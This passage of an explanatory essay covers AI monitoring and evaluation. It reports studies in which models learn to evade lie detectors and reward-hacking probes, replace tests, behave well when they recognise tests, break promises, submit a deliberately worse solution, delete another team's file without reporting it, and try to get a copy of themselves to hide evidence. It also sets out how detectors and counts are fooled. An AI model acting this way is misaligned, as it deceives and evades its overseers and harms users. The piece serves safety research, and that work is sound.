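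This means that a fall in admissions from one generation of models to the next could have a second cause, just as better gloves were a second possible cause of the fall in minor injuries at Network Rail. For example, an older model might mention 90 of its 100 hacks because it has to plan them in writing, while a newer one mentions 60 of 100 because it can do the simpler ones without a written plan. That fall would be as large as the one in the Gemini illustration, even with no penalty. Google's comparison largely avoids this problem because it tracked mentions within each training run, after pretraining had finished.

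Redwood's post on Anthropic suggests how the two causes differ. A penalty probably affects mainly whether a model tends to write down thoughts it could leave out, and does less to reduce its need to write, whereas better pretraining does reduce that need. If so, a method like that of Anwar and colleagues might restore the tendency, but a developer could not count on it to make the model need to write again.

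Wang and colleagues also examined how well models can control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control. The researchers consider this control and the ability to work without written reasoning to be imperfect proxies for how much a reader can learn from the reasoning, but they expect learning from it to become harder as models improve.

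Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had been more optimistic. Its tests found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that more training after pretraining made them worse at it. This second result is hard to reconcile with the later finding about reinforcement learning. The kind of training may matter as well as the amount, and so may the developer. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any current model, which nobody knew when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

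The UK's AI Security Institute has since found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it expected. The finding, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), is based on the institute's tests of leading models before release. Such tests can show that a model's reasoning has become less useful to a reader, but to find out how much of the loss came from a penalty, a developer would have to train the same base model twice, with and without the penalty.

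## Putting a misbehaviour detector into an AI model's reward

A developer can also run a detector on a model's answers instead of its written reasoning, and lower the score of any answer the detector flags. Whether this makes the model more honest depends on how the detector errs. Random misses give the model no pattern to learn, but if the detector always misses a certain kind of lie, training can teach the model to tell that kind.

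### An experiment with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this with 65,000 invented situations in which an AI assistant often has something awkward to admit. Each has a question, a truthful answer and a lie. In one, a faulty filter has made an app recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the lie denies any incidents. They counted an answer as a lie only if it directly contradicted the information given to the model.

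The setup imitates a developer with two groups of reviewers. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice the lie. Expensive reviewers notice lies and reject them, but the developer cannot afford to show them everything. It therefore trains a lie detector on 5 percent of the examples and sends the expensive reviewers only the answers the detector flags. The detector is a simple classifier that uses the activity in a middle layer of the model.

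No real reviewers took part. Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie a value of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, and a formula turned these values into choices:

chance of preferring the lie = e^(value of lie) ÷ [e^(value of lie) + e^(value of truth)]

The simulated reviewers therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73 percent of the time, and a detected lie 12 percent of the time. (The paper gives 5 percent for detected lies, which does not follow from its own values.)

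Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, in two ways. The first was a form of reinforcement learning in which the model wrote eight answers to each question, and a reward model trained to imitate the reviewers' preferences scored them. In the second, the model learned directly from the prepared pairs of answers without writing any of its own. The lie detector affected only the reviewers' choices, so it influenced the model indirectly in both cases.

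### When lying should stop paying

Let p be the detection rate for lies. A model that lies without regard to the detector earns −1 with probability p and 2 otherwise:

average reward for lying = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 3p

Telling the truth always earns 1, so lying has a higher average reward only when 2 − 3p is greater than 1, that is, when p is below one third. The manager earlier made the same comparison between preventing an event and keeping quiet about it. A detector that catches 70 percent of lies should be more than good enough, because lying then earns −0.1 on average.

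A detector can also save the developer a lot of money. Suppose, using figures close to a case in Cundy and Gleave's appendix, that 12,000 of 120,000 answers are lies and the developer can pay for 18,000 expensive checks. If it checks answers at random, it catches 15 percent of the lies, and the average reward for a lie is still 1.55. If it instead uses 3,000 checks to find lies for training a detector, and the rest to check answers the detector flags, it can catch 80 percent of the lies, and the average reward for a lie falls to −0.4.

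### How training finds the lies that escape

The models kept lying at detection rates above one third. Those trained by reinforcement learning lied in over 85 percent of their answers when the rate was below about 75 percent, though other passages in the paper put the turning point nearer 60 or 70 percent. With a detector that caught 57 percent of lies, the trained model lied in 93 percent of its answers, even though random lying would have received a reward of only 0.29. With one that caught 95 percent, the model lied in 8 percent.

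The calculation fails because it assumes that p stays the same during training. Cundy and Gleave measured p on lies that other AI models had written for the dataset, but the model in training can come to favour different lies. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of lie, and the detector always catches seven of them and never catches the other three. Its detection rate is 70 percent, and a model that tells all ten kinds equally often earns −0.1 on average. If the model comes to tell only the three kinds that are never caught, the detection rate falls to zero without any change to the detector, and the model earns 2 every time.

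The one-third rule therefore applies to the share of the trained model's lies that the detector catches, which the developer cannot measure before training. In the experiment, the detectors used for labelling missed nearly all the lies told by the models trained with them.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find lies that escape the detector because the model tries several answers to each question. If each of eight lies had an independent 30 percent chance of escaping, at least one would escape 94 percent of the time. With a 5 percent chance, the figure would be 34 percent. Lies told in answer to the same question tend to be similar, so the true figures are probably lower, but repeated attempts still increase the chance that at least one lie escapes.

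The detector remained somewhat useful. Many lies from the model trained with the 57 percent detector still scored as more suspicious than truthful answers, but not high enough to cross the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms.

### What kept the models honest

The most reliable protection was a high detection rate, and Cundy and Gleave recommend more than 90 percent. They trained the reward model on 58,500 pairs of answers. A detector that catches 57 percent of lies leaves about 25,000 undetected, while one that catches 95 percent leaves about 2,900. With fewer examples, the reward model has more trouble learning what the undetected lies have in common, so it cannot steer the model towards them.

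This protection weakens as the reward model gets better at learning. Cundy and Gleave also tried a reward model that learned from the exact rewards instead of the reviewers' choices. At a detection rate of 88 percent, it recognised about 35 percent of the lies that the detector missed, and the models trained with it lied in about 25 percent of their answers. At a detection rate of 70 percent, those figures were about 55 and 90 percent. Cundy and Gleave doubted that better recognition could explain the whole jump. Still, models trained with this reward model became mostly honest only above a detection rate of about 75 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the ordinary one. A developer should therefore not treat any detection rate as permanently safe.

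Raising the detection rate also means accepting more false alarms:

| Truthful answers wrongly flagged | Lies detected |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 68% |
| 1% | about 91% |
| more than 10% | more than 99% |

Going from the first row to the second adds about 530 false alarms among 58,500 truthful answers. This small increase is worth accepting because it moves the detection rate from a range where models often learned to lie to one where they mostly did not.

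False alarms are more harmful if nobody checks them. In a variant of the experiment, the developer punished every flagged answer without checking it, which would save about 48,600 expensive checks in a typical case. The results were similar for detection rates up to about 90 percent, but lying increased again above that. Cundy and Gleave suggest that punishing truthful answers gave the reward model extra information about what the detector reacts to. These were early results, and one unusually dishonest model accounted for part of the increase.

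Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also helped. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the model's original behaviour:

score = reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much more likely training has made the model's answers. Suppose the starting model would tell a certain undetected lie once in every 1,000 answers, and training makes it tell that lie every time. The distance is then log(1,000), or about 6.9. Suppose also that the lie scores 1 point more than the truth before the penalty, which is β times the distance. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 and the lie still scores higher, but if β is 0.2, the penalty is 1.38 and the truth scores higher.

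When the experiment's detection rate was about 70 percent, roughly 90 percent of answers were undetected lies at β below 0.05, and the share of lies fell towards zero as β increased. At a detection rate of about 90 percent, β made much less difference. The method worked because the starting model rarely lied, and it would preserve a dishonest model's habits just as well. A large β should also make it harder for a model to learn anything useful that is far from its original behaviour. The experiment could not measure this effect because its dataset had ratings only for honesty.

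Models that learned only from the prepared pairs lied in under 25 percent of answers at realistic detection rates, whatever the value of β. One model trained with a detector that caught 82 percent of lies lied in 15 percent of its answers. At that detection rate, the simulated reviewers would have preferred the lie in about 23 percent of pairs, so the model seems to have learned their general preference for lies without learning which lies the detector misses. But a model that lies in one in seven answers is hardly trustworthy, and this kind of training usually produces less capable models than reinforcement learning does.

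### Three tasks that reward cheating

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied cheating that emerged during training without any examples or instructions to encourage it. They trained Qwen3-4B, an even smaller open model, on three tasks with flawed rewards:

| Task | What the developer wants | How the model can cheat |
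|---|---|---|
| Programming | Code that passes a set of tests | Replace the tests |
| Medical advice | The answer a doctor gave | Agree with the patient's mistaken suggestion |
| Short biographies | An accurate, detailed and well-written paragraph | Invent facts to add detail |

The researchers ran every version of the training ten times, because cheating may appear in one run and not in another. The model answered without written reasoning, so the detectors could use only its answers or its internal activity. One detector was a probe, a small classifier of the internal activity, trained on examples unrelated to the three tasks. The other was a judge, a much larger model that read the answer along with a general description of reward hacking. In the simplest design, a flagged answer lost as many points as a correct answer earned.

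In the programming task, this simple design failed in most runs. Wong and colleagues counted a run as a failure if hacks outnumbered correct programs by the end, or if the model had stopped producing sensible programs. Training with the judge left the model only slightly better at programming than before, and training with the probe left it slightly worse.

The rewards help explain these failures. A program that runs earns 0.5 points, and one that passes the tests earns another 3. A successful hack therefore earns 3.5, or 0.5 if the detector flags it and takes away 3. Suppose the detector is right about 90 percent of hacks and 90 percent of honest attempts, and that 35 percent of honest attempts succeed, which was about the average when hacking began to spread:

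hacking = 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

trying honestly = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work is the better choice with this detector. The same calculation gives a less encouraging answer for the detectors that Wong and colleagues built, using the error rates they measured before training:

| Detector | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Hacking earns | Trying earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
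| 90% accurate, random errors | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% accurate, random errors | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | about 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe was too weak to remove the incentive to hack, even before the model adapted to it. The judge was right about 86 percent of the time overall, but mainly because it seldom flagged honest programs. It missed a third of the hacks, so hacking and honest work earned about the same reward. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy could overlook this problem.

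### Random errors and exploitable errors

The first two rows of the table describe simulated detectors. Wong and colleagues could tell exactly which programs were hacks, so they simulated a detector by flipping some of the correct labels at random. The simulated detectors, with 70 and 90 percent accuracy, matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy at both suppressing hacking and preserving the model's programming ability.

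Surprisingly, the 70 percent detector did no worse than the judge, even though, judging by the table, hacking earned much more reward than honest work under it. Its errors had no pattern, so no kind of hack was less likely to be caught than another. The judge's errors had a pattern, and its accuracy fell by 43 percent during training in the first three runs.

Two judges that were about equally good before training could also lead to very different results. Qwen3 235B and a more capable model, GLM 5.1, each caught 67 percent of hacks before training, with almost the same overall accuracy. After training, the model trained with GLM 5.1 as its judge solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, while the one trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7 percent. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

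The same distinction applies to errors in scoring the task itself. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on arithmetic with deliberately unreliable scorers. When the scorer made random errors, the models learned more slowly but mostly reached a similar level eventually. When it accepted every answer that contained a particular word, the outcome depended on the word. One word tended to appear alongside sound reasoning, and a model trained with it stopped improving at 64 percent correct. Another tended to appear alongside a bad habit, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. With a perfect scorer, the model reached 86 percent.

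The scorer's initial number of errors did not predict how much it harmed the models. One version accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. Another accepted them only on one side of the right answer, so it made fewer mistakes at first. The models trained with it still ended up worse, probably because it pushed them consistently in one direction.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty scoring and reached the same general conclusion, that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. It also describes exceptions. One Qwen model scored 72 percent on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions, compared with 76 percent without flips. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30 percent were flipped. Some flaws do little harm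 because the model never learns to exploit them. In one study, programming tests that accepted some bad programs raised the score during training but did not affect the model's results on better tests.

The review also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, as Wong and colleagues did. The difference between random and exploitable errors has a clear explanation that should apply to other models, but the size of the effect may differ.

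### How strong the penalty should be

A larger penalty should make hacking less attractive. With the 90 percent detector, halving the penalty to 1.5 points would raise the reward for hacking to 2.15, above the 1.40 for honest work. Doubling the original penalty to 6 points would lower the reward for hacking to −1.9, while honest work would earn 0.95.

The programming experiments partly confirmed this. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking, and the model learned to hack without first having to evade the detector. Wong and colleagues then compared runs by how large the penalty was relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps of training. The larger this relative penalty was, the less often the model hacked, with a correlation of −0.65.

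But stronger penalties from the probe also led to more evasion, though this relationship was weaker, with a correlation of 0.24 between the relative size of the penalty and the amount of evasion. The researchers measured evasion by how far training had changed the model's internal activity in ways that lowered the probe's score. In the harshest design, the penalty rose with the probe's score and had double weight. In 40 percent of those runs, the model stopped producing sensible programs because avoiding the penalty had become worth more than solving the problem.

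A detector can become less accurate during training even when the model doesn't learn to hack. In one run with a very sensitive probe, hacking never took hold, but the probe at first flagged about 60 percent of the model's programs, all of them false alarms. Training gradually reduced the false alarms by changing the model's internal activity. When the researchers later tested the probe on a standard set of hacks, its detection rate had dropped from 89 to 48 percent. The developer would have seen no hacks and hardly any alarms, and might not have noticed that the probe now missed about half of the test hacks.

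Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, removes the reward for evading the detector. With the probe, this prevented the change in internal activity entirely. But it also removes the penalty that deters hacking. Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every successful hack, 4 of the 10 runs ended in hacking. The labels did not cover programs whose attempt to replace the tests failed, or programs that replaced the tests but also solved the problem. Training could still reward those, and replacing the tests became more common.

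Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, avoided this gap by training their detector to recognise attempted shortcuts whether or not they worked. They used it to penalise Qwen3-8B on programming problems, where passing the visible tests earned 1 point and failing earned nothing. A hack that the detector is certain about therefore earns 1 minus the penalty:

| Largest penalty | A fully detected hack earns | An honest failure earns | Share of passing programs that cheated |
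|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 10 | −9 | 0 | 3% |

With a penalty of 0.5, a model that cannot solve a problem earns more reward by cheating and getting caught than by failing honestly. With a penalty of 1, both earn the same, and cheating fell to zero only after much longer training. Across several versions of the experiment, penalties of 2 or 10 reduced cheating from 82–91 percent of passing programs to 1–5 percent. Honest passes rose from 5–8 percent of all attempts to 27–32 percent, and the detector stayed accurate throughout.

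Strong penalties therefore do not always lead to evasion. Jiang and colleagues trained their detector on examples of the same model doing the same kind of task, whereas Wong and colleagues trained their simple probes on unrelated examples. When Jiang and colleagues applied their strongest penalty with a cruder detector that used only the text, the detector lost its accuracy and cheating returned to 46 percent of passing programs. The penalty was equally strong with both of their detectors, so the difference lay in how easily the model could learn to evade each one.

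The good result may not carry over to less artificial conditions. The model had instructions to pass the tests by any means necessary, which probably made cheating more common and more obvious. Training also lasted at most 360 steps, and a detector that works for that long could still fail later.

### Easier problems and more sensitive detectors

Wong and colleagues found that easier problems also reduced hacking. They compared programming problems that the untrained model solved 20 percent of the time with problems it solved 49 percent of the time. Without any detector, all ten runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy ones. When hacking appeared on the easy problems, it took about 70 steps longer on average. Doubling the length of training on the easy problems made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

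The comparison of average rewards cannot explain this, because without a detector a hack always earns at least as much as honest work. The likely reason is that this kind of training compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. If a proportion s of the answers earn full marks, the advantage of earning full marks, measured in standard deviations, is

advantage = √[(1 − s) ÷ s]

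A hack that gets full marks has an advantage of 2 when 20 percent of answers succeed, but only 1 when half succeed. At the higher success rate, training reinforces each hack about half as strongly and reinforces many more honest solutions.

Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned from the programming task to the other two. They lowered the detectors' thresholds so that they would catch more hacks, and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge, and dropped the answers that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. The table compares the results with training that used no detector:

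| Task | Detector | Simple design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | No reduction in hacking | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical advice | Judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

In the medical task, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the flaw in its reward. The judge did this without lowering the quality of the advice, while the probe lowered it by 1.2 points. The improved probe caught 75 percent of hacks in advance, compared with 18 percent for the simple version, but it also flagged 48 percent of honest answers. Penalising the flagged answers would have severely punished honest work, whereas dropping them only left the model with fewer examples to learn from.

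The improved judge almost eliminated invented biographies, but the model still learned less than it could have. Evidence supported 32 percent of the claims in its biographies, compared with 11 percent without a detector and 49 percent when the reward had no flaw. The probe did poorly on this task because it caught only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged during training, down from 68 percent in earlier tests. Using easier examples and dropping flagged answers made the probe slightly less effective, so improvements that work on one task may not help on another.

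### From small models to the largest ones

Cundy and Gleave compared models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and found no clear trend in how much they lied. All three were mostly honest when the detection rate was above 90 percent. The largest current models are far bigger, and size could have opposing effects. In tests on models with up to 70 billion parameters, lie detectors became slightly better at telling lies from truth as the models grew. But larger reward models should need fewer examples to learn which lies escape detection. Developers of reasoning models also tend to use very small values of β, which would weaken the protection that comes from starting with an honest model. Wong and colleagues used 0.001, at which the penalty for the lie in the earlier example would be less than 0.01 points.

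The break-even point also depends on the artificial preferences Cundy and Gleave chose. If reviewers valued an undetected lie at 1.2 instead of 2, random lying would stop scoring higher than honesty at a detection rate of 9 percent instead of 33 percent. Real reviewers would differ from one another and care about more than whether an answer was true. But as long as some kind of lie escapes detection and scores higher than the truth, the reward gives the model an incentive to find it.

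In all these experiments, researchers could check the truth without the detector. Cundy and Gleave had written the facts into each situation, and Wong and colleagues could run the original tests. A developer who has only the detector could mistake a model that lies in 93 percent of its answers for an honest one.

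## Judging AI models and their developers by misbehaviour counts

Developers test a model, change it, test it again and release the version with the best result. That version may misbehave less, or the test may detect less of its misbehaviour. The same uncertainty arises when developers choose between training runs by how much misbehaviour appears in the models' written reasoning.

### Choosing the version with the best score

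Suppose a developer is choosing between three versions of a model, and that each version behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Then

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

| Version | Misbehaves when it sees no test | Tests it recognises | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| B | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| C | 6% | 90% | 0.6% |

The developer would release C, the worst of the three. If all three versions recognised the same share of tests, the scores would rank them correctly.

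Chance can mislead the developer too. If ten versions all misbehave in 5 percent of tasks, and the developer tests each on 100 tasks, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one will misbehave in two tasks or fewer. That version would look better than it is, and its advantage would probably disappear if the developer tested it again on new tasks. Version C, however, would keep its good score as long as it recognised the new tasks as tests.

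### Models that behave well for the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines a more general reason why good scores can mislead. The paper is a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that is trying to do what the developer wants.

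To test whether a model was reward-seeking, the researchers trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides in which the grader preferred one way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code the way the grader prefers in its own documents, the model is reward-seeking.

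The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader and someone else. In early trials, the documents described only one authority's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might treat that as a test. When they showed GPT-5.5 an open conflict between a grader and users, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

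They measured reward-seeking as a gap in log-odds:

gap = log[p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is how often the model does something when it believes the grader prefers it, and p₂ is how often it does it when it believes the grader prefers the opposite. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

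They then examined four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from a run that improved the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, grew as training went on. Conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

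The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set described the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
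|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

If a model expected honesty to be graded, its developer would see broken promises fall from 24 to 9 percent during training and might conclude that the model was becoming more honest. Under the other belief, broken promises more than doubled. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

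Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations. Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. They found that neither these nor several others adequately explained the results. But the evidence of growth comes from one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and checkpoints that OpenAI had not yet given any safety training. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much.

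Learning to cheat seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Redwood Research had trained two open models on programming tasks in which they learned to alter the tests. On one coding choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points before this training and 15 after. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to alter them.

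### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI and Apollo Research had met a related problem a year earlier, when they tried to train misbehaviour away. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information the model should have disclosed. They taught o3 to reason about written principles against such actions before it acted. Covert actions fell from 13 percent of test runs to 0.4 percent.

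The models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied whether the reasoning contained such remarks, models acted covertly less often with them than without them. The researchers therefore could not rule out that recognising tests explained part of the fall in covert actions.

Test recognition could in principle explain the whole drop. A model that acts covertly 13 percent of the time when it doesn't notice a test, but recognises 97 percent of tests and behaves well in those, would also score about 0.4 percent. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, and the principles may well have changed how the model acts. Højmark and colleagues also report, as a preliminary finding from the same experiments, that the safety training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

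Counting remarks about tests is also an unreliable measure of recognition, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5 percent of attempts, including some where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Mythos Preview once obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

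Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without writing that down. Its scores deserve more trust than GPT-5.5's in the first case but not in the second, where they may deserve less.

### Safety training that worked in conversation

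A test can miss misbehaviour because it covers the wrong kind of task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew it could cheat on. Around the time that successful cheating passed 2 percent of attempts, the model began to do worse on all six tests of more serious misbehaviour. In some of these tests, models sabotaged research or pretended to share their developer's aims.

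The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. It behaved well in conversation-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model takes many steps with tools such as a code editor. A developer who ran only the conversation-like tests would have thought the problem was solved.

This may have happened because training on conversations taught the model only how to behave in conversations, so the model need not have been hiding anything. More varied safety training worked better, which fits that explanation.

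Cheating is a less reliable precursor of sabotage when the developer's training methods are unknown. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated in over 99 percent of attempts, but its more serious misbehaviour was 75 to 90 percent lower than without the instruction. Two models with equally high cheating rates can therefore pose very different risks, and judging the risk of sabotage from a cheating rate requires some knowledge of how the developer trained the model. The reason for the drop may be that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to defy its developer by cheating.

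### The current rankings

The AI security company Gray Swan now publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which ranks 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, that Gray Swan ran each variant five times, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven best scores.

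| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences are less certain. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so it could plausibly cheat almost as rarely as the leader or about as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

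A test of this size also cannot measure rare events. If a model did something catastrophic once in 10,000 tasks, a 500-run test would have only a 5 percent chance of catching it. Gray Swan's score can help predict such events only if they share causes with ordinary cheating.

A public ranking gives developers a commercial reason to reduce cheating, and some of the changes it rewards are useful. In one scenario, according to Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done. A developer that wants to climb the ranking and so stops its agents from doing this also helps its customers.

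But the ranking counts runs with any cheating and ignores how much harm they do, so a run with a harmless shortcut counts as much as one that destroys a colleague's work. An agent that gave up on every task would get the best possible score, zero. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers cannot train on them directly. They can still train on similar ones, and models might learn to recognise this type of scenario.

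A model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document. A developer under pressure to improve one score may put less work into the others, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to developers.

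### How the auditor changes the count

Counts of cheating also depend heavily on how closely auditors look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit by the security company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from the same collection of exercises, or in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. Dreadnode examined each attempt and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successes. Models had looked up published solutions or read the answers from the testing system's files. On average they passed 41.5 percent of the exercises but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. The audits covered different models and attempts, so closer checking does not explain the whole gap between them.

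Dreadnode then told the models not to search for solutions, and in a harsher version listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. The harshest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. They also shifted the cheating from web searches towards probing the testing system, so an auditor who checked only web searches would have overestimated the improvement. Four models cheated more when told not to.

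The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in the institute's hacking tests cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Models often didn't admit to cheating when the institute asked them afterwards, so a count based on models' own reports would be much too low.

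Developers revise their own tests as well. After OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, it updated some of its alignment tests and removed a chart comparing different measures because it thought the chart was confusing. It also added examples to distinguish two labels, one for gaming oversight and one for reasoning about how a test works. These changes may be improvements. OpenAI published the model's results on both the old and new versions, which readers need in order to tell whether a score changed because of the model or the test.

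### METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found in June 2026 that cheating can make a model's abilities as hard to judge as its intentions. It uses a measure called the time horizon. If a model has a time horizon of two hours, it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon, as METR (2026) reports, depended almost entirely on how the testers treated such attempts:

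| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | outside the test's reliable range |

Counting cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three figures reliable and relied partly on other test results from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

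METR found the openness of the misbehaviour reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch a model cheating and concealing its mistakes, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR credited OpenAI's monitoring of models in use inside the company and its practice of not training against written reasoning. But it warned that it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

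A low misbehaviour count can be good news and still raise the chance of the worst case, so there can be reason to worry about a low count as well as a high one. Suppose that before testing a new model, a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it misbehaves as openly as the last one, a 40 percent chance that it is safer and a 10 percent chance that it has learned to hide its misbehaviour. A very low count rules out the first possibility. The chance that the model is safer doubles to 80 percent, but the chance that it is hiding misbehaviour also doubles, to 20 percent. More tests of the same kind would not change these proportions. The researcher would need evidence that differs between a safer model and one that hides its misbehaviour, such as how the model behaves when its inputs strongly suggest that nobody is watching.

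### A model that OpenAI did not release

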